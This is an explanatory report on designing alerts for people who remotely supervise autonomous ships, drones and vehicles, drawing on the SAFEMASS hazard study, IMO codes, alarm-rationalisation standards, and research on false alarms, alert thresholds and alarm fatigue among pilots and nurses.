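# Alert design for people who supervise autonomous systems from a distance

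## What remote supervisors are alerted to, and why

In remote supervision, software does the routine driving, flying or steering while a person elsewhere, called a remote operator, keeps watch and can intervene. Companies use it, or plan to, for ships, drones and driverless cars. Remote operators work in a remote operations centre, and one operator often looks after several vehicles, so at any given moment nobody is watching most of them.

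Remote supervisors rely on alerts to learn of things they might have noticed themselves on board. An alert is any signal of an abnormal condition that needs an operator's attention, whatever its urgency. Officers on the bridge of an ordinary ship get alerts too, but they have been looking at the same water for hours and usually have some idea what a new alert is about. A remote operator may have been busy with a different vehicle until the alert sounded. Without an alert, that operator may well learn of the problem too late, or only by luck.

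Some alerts interrupt the operator unnecessarily. A false alarm is an alert for a condition that does not exist, such as a collision alarm triggered when the software misclassifies a wave as a boat. A nuisance alarm is an alert for a real condition that requires no action from the operator at that moment, such as a low level in a tank that someone has emptied on purpose.

### Three ships and two operators

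The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned a detailed description of one such centre from DNV GL, a company that certifies ships and advises on risk. The project was called SAFEMASS, where MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ships. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) describes a hypothetical fleet of three identical unmanned cargo ships, each 80 metres long with room for about 100 containers, sailing between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark. The crossing is 50 nautical miles, takes about five hours and runs through heavy traffic in the Kattegat. Two people are on duty in a control centre in Gothenburg. The bridge operator supervises navigation, deck and cargo on all three ships, and the engine operator supervises their machinery and electrical systems.

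These ships alter course, speed and even route on their own. The proposed definition of their level of autonomy has the operator "always informed of all decisions taken by the system". Øie and colleagues interpret this as constant access to the information rather than constant watching, because one person could not follow every decision of three ships at once. The software alerts the operator only when it cannot classify an object with enough confidence, when another vessel moves in a way it did not predict, when an unusual radio call comes in, when it picks up a distress signal, or when its planned manoeuvre conflicts with the collision regulations. Until then, the operator does what the study calls discontinuous monitoring. An alert is the cue to switch to full monitoring of one ship, which takes attention away from the other two.

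### The four maritime priorities

Ships already have a graded vocabulary for alerts. It comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009) sorts alerts into four priorities:

- An **emergency alarm** means immediate danger to human life or to the ship and its machinery, and calls for immediate action. The fire alarm is one.
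- An **alarm** means a condition that needs immediate attention and action to keep the ship's navigation and operation safe, such as a fault in the steering gear.
- A **warning** means a changed condition that is not immediately hazardous but may become so if nobody acts.
- A **caution** is the lowest priority. The condition does not justify a warning but still needs attention beyond the ordinary.

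The same fault can trigger a more serious alert as it worsens. When water enters the hold of a bulk carrier, one sensor sets off an alarm, and a second sensor higher up sets off an emergency alarm if the water reaches it. In the strict maritime sense, "alarm" refers to only one of the four kinds of alert, although people use it for all four in everyday speech.

The scheme assumes there is a crew on board. Several of the emergency alarms exist to get people out of danger, for example before a fire-extinguishing gas fills a compartment, and on an empty ship there is nobody to warn. The distinction between alerts that need action now and those that can wait still applies when supervision moves ashore, and it matters more there because the operator has to prioritize alerts from several ships.

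### One alert from detection to clearing

The first scenario in Øie and colleagues' hazard log follows an alert from start to finish. Another vessel approaches one of the three ships from starboard on a collision course. The collision regulations require the unmanned ship to give way, but it has no room because a third vessel is to starboard on the same heading and speed, and a fourth is astern.

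The ship's sensors detect the approaching vessel and the software classifies it correctly. It then calculates how close the two will come and how soon, and sends a collision alarm with both figures to Gothenburg. For less serious conditions, designers often add a short delay before the alert so that a normal fluctuation does not trigger it. Under IMO rules, a new alarm appears as a flashing light with a sound. In the SAFEMASS centre, the most critical alarms also appear on a large shared display, with basic information on the problem and the kind of help the ship needs.

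The bridge operator can silence the alarm, which only stops the sound, or acknowledge it, which confirms receipt and turns the flashing light steady. The operator still has to use radar, the electronic chart and cameras to work out what is happening, and perhaps call the other vessels by radio. The operator then either sets a new waypoint, which keeps the vessel under automatic control, or takes manual control. The light stays on until the danger has passed, and nobody can reset the alarm before then. If a second fault occurs in the meantime, the flashing and the sound start again.

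IMO wrote these rules for equipment on board. Øie and colleagues assumed that a shore centre would have an equivalent system, adapted to several ships, so they kept the sequence in their design without evidence from trials ashore.

The hazard log has an entry for nearly every step in an operator's response to an alarm. The operator may be asleep and not acknowledge the alarm, or may deal with several alarms in the wrong order. The alarm may come too late, or the situation may be too complicated, for the operator to understand it in time. The operator may also take manual control, resolve the conflict and forget to switch the ship back to automatic. In another entry, the operator acknowledges the alarm but lets the ship carry on because they trust the automation too much. This failure is hard to design for because the steady light shown after acknowledgement looks the same whether or not anyone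 is dealing with the problem.

### Failures without an alarm, and alarms without a response

The log, which has 50 entries, comes from a two-day workshop at DNV GL's offices in Høvik, Norway, on 15 and 16 October 2019. Five of the eight listed participants were from DNV GL, and the others were from the European agency, the Norwegian maritime authority and a ship management company. DNV GL staff had filled in parts of the worksheets beforehand. The group went through navigation tasks and traffic scenarios, including a regatta and water full of kayaks, and asked at each point what could go wrong, using prompts such as "check omitted" or "operation incomplete".

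Øie and colleagues used 45 of them to build a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The accident at the top is a failure to avoid a collision. Four branches cover the steps at which the ship can fail: detecting an object, analysing the situation, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. A fifth covers cases where supervision is lost altogether, through a power cut, a broken link or an empty control room, and the ship also fails to reach a safe state, the condition of least risk available to it. In most of the first four branches, the step fails only if the automation fails and the operator doesn't make up for it, either because they don't notice or because they notice but can't do the job.

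The tree has no probabilities because Øie and colleagues had no valid data for the events and did not trust experts to estimate them reliably. They also did not observe operators at work. The tree is best read as a careful account of how alerting could fail in such a centre, and it does not show which failures are most likely.

Their leading concern is the failure that raises no alarm. If the software does not detect that it has missed a small boat, it cannot alert the operator. Misclassifying a vessel can be worse than failing to classify it. When the software mistakes a fishing vessel for a cargo ship, it predicts the vessel's movements from the wrong category, and both the automation and the operator proceed as if nothing were wrong. Catching the error depends on the operator happening to look at that vessel at that time. The concept fleet is especially exposed to such failures because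 Øie and colleagues assumed that its ships cannot always detect when their own performance has degraded. The ships' alarms report isolated faults and outside threats, and are not based on a diagnosis that combines data from several systems.

The second concern is an alarm that goes off but has no effect. The operator may miss it in an alarm flood, when more alerts arrive in a short period than an operator can read and handle. The operator may also have alarm fatigue, a slower or more careless response to alerts after many that needed no action, or may be occupied with another ship or out of the room. The tree lists the same causes for detection, classification, analysis, planning and action, so a badly designed alarm system would weaken the operator's role as backup at every step.

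Some of the more specific entries show how such trouble would start. In one, an operator who has to override two ships at once faces too many alarms, which the workshop attributed to having only one bridge operator. In another, a communication link comes back after an outage and delivers everything that happened during it at once. In a third, an operator changes the settings because there are too many alarms, then goes off shift without mentioning it, so the next operator watches the ships without knowing what the system no longer reports.

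The recommended measures follow from this. For the operator's side, Øie and colleagues asked for:

- clear visual and audible alarms for system failures, sorted by category and priority;
- notice to the operator "in due time" when a situation exceeds what the software can detect, classify, analyse, plan or carry out, with graded limits for notifications, warnings and alarms;
- a display that shows which ship has failed, in which situation, and whether in analysis, planning or action.

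All of this requires first defining what counts as a failure of each function, which they also recommended. According to the hazard log, alarms should also stay active while a ship is under manual control, operators should be able to understand quickly what happened during an outage once the link returns, and designers should consider whether to let operators change the settings at all. The main proposals for dealing with silent failures are technical: sensors that check their results against one another, self-diagnosis, and a confidence score for each classification.

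These two sets of measures conflict, which the study does not discuss at length. Cross-checks and confidence scores expose silent failures by producing more alerts, which add to the load that leads to floods and fatigue. Deciding how far to go in either direction requires numbers, and the SAFEMASS measures contain none. "Clear" and "in due time" are sound aims, but a designer has to define them before testing a product against them.

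### What the international code asks for

Shipping now has an international text on the subject, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The Maritime Safety Committee adopted it at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it has applied to cargo ships on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. According to IMO (2026), governments are to gain experience with it before a binding version is adopted. IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

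Under the general part of Chapter 13, which covers alerts, the alert system should draw the attention of crew and remote operators to a problem, let them identify and evaluate it, and help them judge urgency when more than one alert is waiting. The principles that follow build on the bridge alert standards for conventional ships, and three of these principles relate directly to the SAFEMASS findings.

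One situation should produce no more than one alert, "if practicable". This is hard to achieve on a ship whose functions depend on each other. For example, salt on a camera lens could set off one alert for the degraded sensor, another for an object the software can no longer classify and a third for the traffic situation it can no longer analyse.

Each alert should also give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. Øie and colleagues point out that a captain called to the bridge can ask the watch officer what has been happening, while a remote operator who comes fresh to a situation has only the displays and perhaps a recording. This principle is in some tension with the first, since an alert that stands for several faults hides the detail. IMO's answer is to direct the operator by sound to the workstation responsible for the function, where the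 cause and related information should be available on request.

The third principle is that the system should be able to minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. Separate provisions cover centres that handle several ships.

These are all goals. The chapter uses "should" throughout and sets no numerical limits on how many alerts an operator may receive per hour, what share of them may be alarms, or how quickly an operator must be able to grasp one. It leaves the designer and the approving authority to decide how many alerts one person can be expected to handle. IMO did, however, specify in the 2009 code that a navigational alert on the bridge should normally reach between 75 and 85 decibels at a distance of one metre, and that flashing indicators should pulse between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second.

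## Deciding which conditions deserve an alert

The MASS Code calls for few alerts, so a designer first has to decide which conditions deserve one. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations met this problem long before ships did, because an engineer can switch on an alarm for almost any measurement in a plant's control system. These process industries use "alarm" for alerts of every priority. Their remedy is alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews every existing or proposed alarm and keeps only those it can justify. Three documents guide the practice: EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association; ISA-18.2, an International Society of Automation (ISA) standard that drew on EEMUA 191; and IEC 62682, an international standard that extends ISA-18.2.

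### The questions in a review

ISA's *Alarm Management Questions That Everyone Asks* defines an alarm as a signal of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". An abnormal condition that needs no timely response therefore doesn't qualify. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* describes a review in which people from operations, process control, maintenance and safety ask whether each candidate alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator has to act, and whether another alarm already covers the condition. For each alarm that passes, the team writes down the cause, the consequence, the operator's action and the time available.

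The cause matters because many alerts report only a symptom. *Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) describes an operator filling a tank when an alarm reports that the pump has overheated. The pump may be faulty, the storage vessel empty, the pipe blocked or the valve closed, and each needs a different remedy. A team that cannot tell the operator how to distinguish these cases may do better to alert on something closer to the cause, such as a pump running against a closed valve.

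An alert's priority should be determined by the consequence of not responding and the time left to respond. *Principles for alarm system design* (Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, 2001), a guide for offshore oil and gas installations, recommends that about 80% of the alarms that occur should have low priority, 15% the next level up and 5% high priority.

The Directorate also requires an operator response to every alarm. A change that never needs a response is an event and belongs in the log, and a fault that only a technician can fix should go to the technician. But the Directorate accepts "purely cognitive" responses, in which the operator only thinks about the information, so a team can defend almost any message by saying the operator ought to know about it. A stricter reviewer would ask what the operator might do differently after reading the message.

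The last question is whether the operator has enough time. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants alarm levels that let operators complete the defined response before the condition escalates, so the team has to work backwards from the latest moment when that response would still work. Suppose one of the three ships from the SAFEMASS study is closing with another vessel at 15 knots, a quarter of a nautical mile per minute, and can still avoid a collision by turning when they are one mile apart. An operator who has been busy with a different ship needs perhaps six minutes to understand the situation and act. The gap shrinks by 1.5 miles in that time, so the alert has to come when the vessels are 2.5 miles apart.

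In the Kattegat, many vessels come within 2.5 miles and pass harmlessly, so alerting at that distance would produce many unnecessary alerts. Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* describes the same trade-off in process plants. Engineers can gain time by moving an alarm setting closer to normal operation, but noise and inconsequential conditions may then set it off.

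### Four outcomes

Without a review, the operators do the sorting themselves. According to Stanton, control room engineers typically report that they accept an alarm and quickly decide whether to ignore it, monitor it, try a simple fix or investigate. Rationalisation settles part of this in advance, when nobody is under time pressure. The answers lead to four outcomes:

- **Alert the operator** when someone has to weigh the situation and has time to respond.
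- **Act automatically** when a response is necessary but a person could not carry it out in time, or when it leaves nothing to decide.
- **Suppress in some states** when the condition needs a response in certain operating states and is normal in others.
- **Only log** when the condition never needs a response from the operator.

The table applies the review to five conditions from the three-ship fleet. The entries are illustrative. A real team would take its times from the ships' manoeuvring data and from trials with operators.

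| Condition | Cause | Consequence if nobody acts | Operator's action | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel on a collision course, no room to give way | Other traffic to starboard and astern | Collision | Choose a new waypoint or take manual control; call the other vessels | Several minutes | Alert the operator (alarm) |
| Object ahead that the software cannot classify | Possibly a kayak, a buoy or a wave | The ship may predict its movement wrongly | Check the cameras and identify it | A few minutes | Alert the operator (warning) |
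| Loss of the communication link | Equipment fault or poor coverage | The ship sails on unsupervised | None on board, since no command gets through | None | Act automatically, and alert the centre |
| Low level in a tank | A leak, or deliberate emptying | Loss of the contents if it is a leak | Find and isolate the leak | Tens of minutes | Suppress during planned emptying; otherwise alert |
| Routine course change | Normal traffic avoidance | None | None | Not applicable | Only log |

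Two outcomes can apply to the same condition. When the link fails, the ship has to manage on its own, but the operator can still warn nearby traffic and so needs to know. For the tank, the right outcome depends on whether someone has planned to empty it, which the level sensor can't detect. Logging the course change is enough under the SAFEMASS concept, provided the operator can open the log at any time.

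Most of the evidence that rationalisation works comes from individual plants. Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, in *From Alarm Floods to Highly Protected Status*, report that a chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, reduced downtime and improved safety after an overhaul that followed ISA-18.2. The method should work well for a ship's machinery, where a typical alarm compares one measurement with a limit, as it does in a plant. It suits traffic less well, because the software has to predict collisions and infer what half-seen objects are. The review can establish that such a condition deserves an alert, but the team still has to decide how probable the danger must be before the software raises one.

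### How many alerts are true

The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on three quantities. The base rate *b* is how often danger is present among all the occasions on which the system checks for it. The hit rate *h* is the share of dangerous occasions that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of safe occasions that do. On any one occasion, the probability of a true alert is *hb* and the probability of a false one is *f*(1 − *b*). Therefore:

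positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous (*b* = 0.001), and the software alerts on 99% of dangerous encounters (*h* = 0.99) and 1% of safe ones (*f* = 0.01). In 100,000 encounters, 100 are dangerous and the software alerts on 99 of them. It also alerts on 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9%, are true.

A supplier could truthfully advertise this product as having a false-alarm rate of 1%, although 91% of its alerts are false. Even if it caught every danger, its predictive value would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the predictive value to about 50%, as would using the same software in waters where danger is ten times as common. The predictive value measured on one route is therefore weak evidence of its value on another.

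The predictive value also doesn't show how many alerts an operator gets. If each of the three ships has 200 encounters a day and the software checks each encounter once, the centre receives six or seven alerts a day, which is a light load even if nine in ten are false. If the software rechecks each encounter every minute and raises a new alert each time, the load could be many times higher.

### Where to set the threshold

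The software estimates the probability of danger and alerts when the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also produces more false alarms, so a designer can't choose the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Improving one without worsening the other requires a better detector.

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability of danger on a given occasion, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed danger, and assume that correct alerts and correct silence cost nothing. The expected cost of alerting is then (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of staying silent is *p* × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when

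*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should alert whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Most alerts will be above this threshold, so the predictive value (the share of alerts that are true) will be higher than 1%. A system in which only 9% of alerts are true can therefore have the right threshold.

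A designer who considers only the harm from misses has in effect set C_false to zero. The threshold then also falls to zero, and the software should alert whenever there is any chance of danger. Few designers go that far, but Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume misses are worse than false alarms.

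That assumption is usually right, but C_false is easy to underestimate. It includes the operator's time, the attention taken from the other two ships and any unnecessary manoeuvre. It also includes slower responses to later alerts, because people become slower to act on alerts that are usually false. If a collision costs 10,000 units and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is 0.01%. If the full cost of a false alarm is 100 units, the threshold rises to about 1%.

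The rule also assumes that the operator acts on every true alert. If the operator acts on only a share *r* of them, a true alert prevents only *r* × C_miss of harm on average, and the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + *r* × C_miss). In the example with a 1% threshold, the threshold would rise to about 2% if the operator acted on half of the true alerts and C_false stayed the same. But *r* depends on how many false alarms the operator has had, and therefore on the threshold. The designer has to measure how operators respond, because C_false and C_miss alone don't determine the threshold.

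Wickens and Colcombe tested two alert thresholds on 24 student pilots, 12 for each. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while they watched a traffic display with an imperfect conflict alert. One group's alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and the other's produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked better. A moderately low threshold helped, although about 70% of that group's alerts were still true. Wickens and Colcombe advised caution about going much lower, particularly where danger is rare and most alerts would be false. Colcombe reported a less favourable result in her dissertation. In four experiments with this kind of display, alerts with higher false-alarm rates made people worse at tracking and at a memory task.

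### Alerts that show how likely the danger is

With a single threshold, the operator gets the same signal for a 2% chance of danger as for a 98% chance. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which has several levels for different probabilities of danger. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while a simulated warning system helped them monitor four numbers for a signal. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that likelihood displays can improve how people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

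These levels differ from the four maritime priorities, which grade how serious and urgent a condition is. An amber light could mean "probably nothing" on one scale and "real, but not yet dangerous" on the other. A centre that uses both scales needs to display them differently, or the operator may dismiss a real but slow-moving fault as a probable false alarm.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested the idea with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not check the alert against anything else. All three versions raised 68 alerts and differed only in how they graded them.

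| System | Level | Alerts | Share true | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two alert levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Upper warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Lower warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions than those with a single-level alarm, and students with three levels made the fewest. They made fewer unnecessary repairs but missed about as many faulty containers. One reason is that, in the version with two alert levels, about half the faulty containers triggered only a warning, and the students ignored most warnings (see the table). On a ship, where a miss can mean a collision, reducing misses would matter more than reducing unnecessary responses.

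Wiczorek and colleagues also suspected that the extra levels might not explain the gain. Students with three alert levels almost never answered the lowest, so they may have been treating the system as an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this by adding such an alarm to the comparison, with 60 new participants. The higher-threshold alarm and the three-level version both helped people distinguish real faults from false ones better than the original single-level alarm did, but the two-level version did not. People with the higher-threshold alarm also missed the fewest faults. The alarm itself missed more faults than the others, but people responded to it often enough to make up the difference.

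About 69% of the alerts from that alarm were true, close to the 70% in Wickens and Colcombe's better condition. One group did better with a lower threshold and the other with a higher one, but both changes moved the share of true alerts toward a similar level from opposite directions. Two laboratory studies aren't enough to make 70% a target, but they suggest that a designer should try a different single threshold before adding levels.

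Other tests found no benefit from grading. Wickens and Colcombe gave their pilots both a plain alert and one with an extra "maybe" level, and the extra level did not improve performance overall. It increased tracking error in the first experiment, and in the second it made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and blades. When the automated aid was right 90% of the time, students did worse with graded advice than with a plain "danger" or "safe", and worse than the aid would have done alone. At 70% and 80% there was no significant difference. Zhou's evidence is weak because there were only six students at each level of reliability.

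The results may have been mixed because only some participants could check an alert themselves. The students in the chemical plant could not, and an alert level that indicates probability is most useful to someone with no other information. The pilots could look at the traffic and the screeners at the X-ray image. Sorkin and colleagues' participants don't fit this pattern, since they could read the numbers and still benefited. Remote operators fall between these groups because they can check radar and cameras but have to stop watching another ship to do it.

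Danger was also far more common in these later experiments than it is at sea. It was present in 30% of cases in the chemical plant and X-ray tasks, and in roughly half in the pilots' task. In the chemical plant, the top-level alarm caught about 14 of the 30 faulty containers and wrongly flagged about 2 of the 70 good ones, so 88% of these alarms were true. If only one container in 1,000 had been faulty, the formula shows that fewer than 2% would have been true. A designer needs a detector with a much lower false-alarm rate to produce a top-level alarm that operators can trust at sea, and grading the output of a weaker detector will not achieve that rate.

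## Alarm fatigue: how operators come to miss or ignore alerts

Operators tend to act on a smaller share of true alerts (*r* in the threshold formula) as unnecessary alerts accumulate. People usually call the cause alarm fatigue, a term that covers at least four explanations.

Suppose a collision alarm from one of the three SAFEMASS ships sounds in Gothenburg and nobody responds for four minutes. The bridge operator may have learned to distrust the alarm because waves triggered the last nine. Researchers call this learned distrust the cry-wolf effect. The operator may instead have become habituated to the sound, meaning that repetition alone has weakened their response, which can happen even if every alarm is true. The operator may be overloaded because twenty alarms have sounded in the past minute and this one is far down the list. Or the operator may have heard the alarm, believed it and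 decided to steer another ship clear of a ferry first, which is rational if the ferry is closer.

Under all four explanations, the centre's log shows a late acknowledgement, but the remedies differ. A better detector reduces distrust. A different or less frequent sound may help with habituation, and overload calls for fewer alerts or more staff. The operator who dealt with the ferry first made no mistake, although the centre may need a second person on duty. The explanations also overlap. An operator who thinks an alarm is probably false has more reason to finish other work first, so response times alone rarely distinguish distrust from rational choice.

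### Compliance and reliance

Much of the research on distrust uses Meyer's 2001 distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds. Reliance is the tendency to leave the monitored system alone and give full attention to other work while the alert is silent.

In principle, compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on the share of periods without an alert that are safe. In the earlier collision example, 91% of the alerts were false, but only one of the 98,902 encounters without an alert was dangerous. An operator who knew these figures would check each alert before manoeuvring and would not worry when there was no alert. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

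An operator with low compliance responds late, or not at all, to the ship that raised the alert. An operator with low reliance keeps checking a ship that has raised no alert, which leaves less attention for the other two. High reliance is also dangerous, because an operator who assumes that no alert means no problem won't catch a small boat that the software failed to detect.

### Answering some alarms and not others

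Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required thought and hand control, and interrupted it with alarms. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and had three levels of urgency, marked by colour and sounds from civilian cockpits.

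In one experiment, about 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching. They answered roughly three quarters of the alarms when three quarters were true, and roughly one quarter when one quarter were true. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none. The matching suggests distrust more than habituation, since repetition alone would not explain why the response rate settled near the share of true alarms.

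Probability matching, which means answering alarms at the same rate as they are true, performs badly when people can't tell which alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random 75% of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time and ignores a quarter of the real dangers. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. If only 25% of alarms are true, matching leaves three quarters of the real dangers unanswered.

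If remote operators behaved the same way, *r* would fall with the predictive value. An operator using the collision software whose alerts were 9% true would act on about 9% of the true ones. This is an extrapolation, because Bliss and colleagues tested no predictive value below 25%, and a remote operator can look at the radar before deciding. People also don't always match their response rate to the predictive value. When Wiczorek and colleagues gave students three alert levels, the students answered every alert at the top level and almost none at the lowest.

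### Imperfect alerts in simulated drone flights

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment on a task closer to remote supervision. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of locations, inspected each one by camera and reported what they saw. Along the way, they searched the camera picture for small camouflaged targets and watched a set of gauges for system failures. There were ten failures in all, each lasting 30 seconds.

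One group of pilots had no alert for failures, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alerts that the researchers rated 60% reliable. One of these alerts produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced one false alarm and three misses. The researchers told the pilots whether to expect mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
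|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges, quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

In quiet periods, every group detected every failure, and pilots with any kind of alert responded in about two to three seconds. But when failures coincided with a camera inspection, pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms detected fewer than half of them, far fewer than pilots with no alert did. Distrust of the alert did little harm until checking meant leaving another task.

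Eye tracking showed that during busy periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alert and 4 seconds for those with the miss-prone alert. They then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alert group examining the gauges before they responded.

As the theory predicts, pilots who expected misses complied at once when an alert sounded, but in quiet periods they spent more than three times as much of their viewing time on the gauges as the perfect-alert group did. They also found the fewest targets, although these differences were only marginally significant. The study had about ten pilots per group and few failures per pilot, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

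Unexpectedly, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no alert, even though their alert missed only one failure. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms damage reliance as well as compliance, using aids that made many more errors. They asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure. One imperfect aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alerts were true. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

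After a true alert, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that unaided students took to spot comparable failures. They also tracked worse than unaided students in the seconds before any alert sounded, which suggests that the false alarms had led them to watch the gauge rather than rely on the aid, even though it never missed a failure.

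Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. Frequent alerts may interrupt other work. People also notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss, so false alarms may make the whole aid seem unreliable. Or people may check the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alert faster. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. The evidence on other tasks is less consistent. Wickens and Colcombe also found that pilots complied less with a cockpit alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but the pilots' tracking improved.

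The comparison between false alarms and misses applies poorly to a remote operations centre. Students with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed, because they knew it was unreliable and had only one gauge to watch. The screen also flashed green or red after each trial, so they learned of every mistake within 30 seconds. An operator supervising three ships may never learn that the software overlooked a kayak that passed safely, and so keep relying on it too much. False alarms may well harm a remote operator's attention more than misses do, but misses remain more dangerous.

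### Nurses and bedside alarms

Hospital nurses resemble remote operators in that each nurse looks after several patients and is often out of the room when an alarm sounds. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in 40 sessions totaling 210 hours, half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, which gave the room number and the word "monitor" but not what was wrong.

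Using the video, the researchers judged an alarm actionable if it correctly reported the patient's condition and that condition called for treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward were not actionable. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present, the researchers timed how long nurses took to enter the room or look in through a door or window. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

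| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Time by which nurses had answered 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 18.6 min |
| | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 22.5 min |
| | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 32.0 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 25.0 min |
| | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 44.6 min |
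| | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold from the lowest group to the highest. On the ward, the median barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. For the patients with the most alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within about eight minutes but left a quarter unanswered for almost an hour. Habituation to the sound should slow most responses, so the ward pattern looks more like nurses choosing which alarms to answer, although 58 alarms is a small sample.

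The study can't establish that the earlier alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' condition, and a child who triggers 80 alarms in two hours may differ from one who triggers ten. A nurse may also have been busy with another patient. All filming took place during the day on weekdays, and the nurses knew about the cameras. Four said this had made them respond faster.

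A larger study led by Bonafide looked for those other influences by following 38 nurses and 100 children over 551 hours. Livernois, in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses typically responded in 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more. Nurses with a year's experience or less took 4.4 minutes, while more experienced nurses took 8.8. Response times increased by 15% with every hour of the shift. Nurses responded to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes.

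Several of these differences look like reasonable judgements. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses came faster when no family member was at the bedside, and faster to a patient whose alarm they had already responded to. They reached the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which the hospital takes as a sign that they were good at predicting which alarms would matter, but this finding is based on only 50 alarms. The slower responses of experienced nurses are harder to explain as good judgement alone. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that years of exposure to unnecessary alarms may matter more than exposure in the previous few hours.

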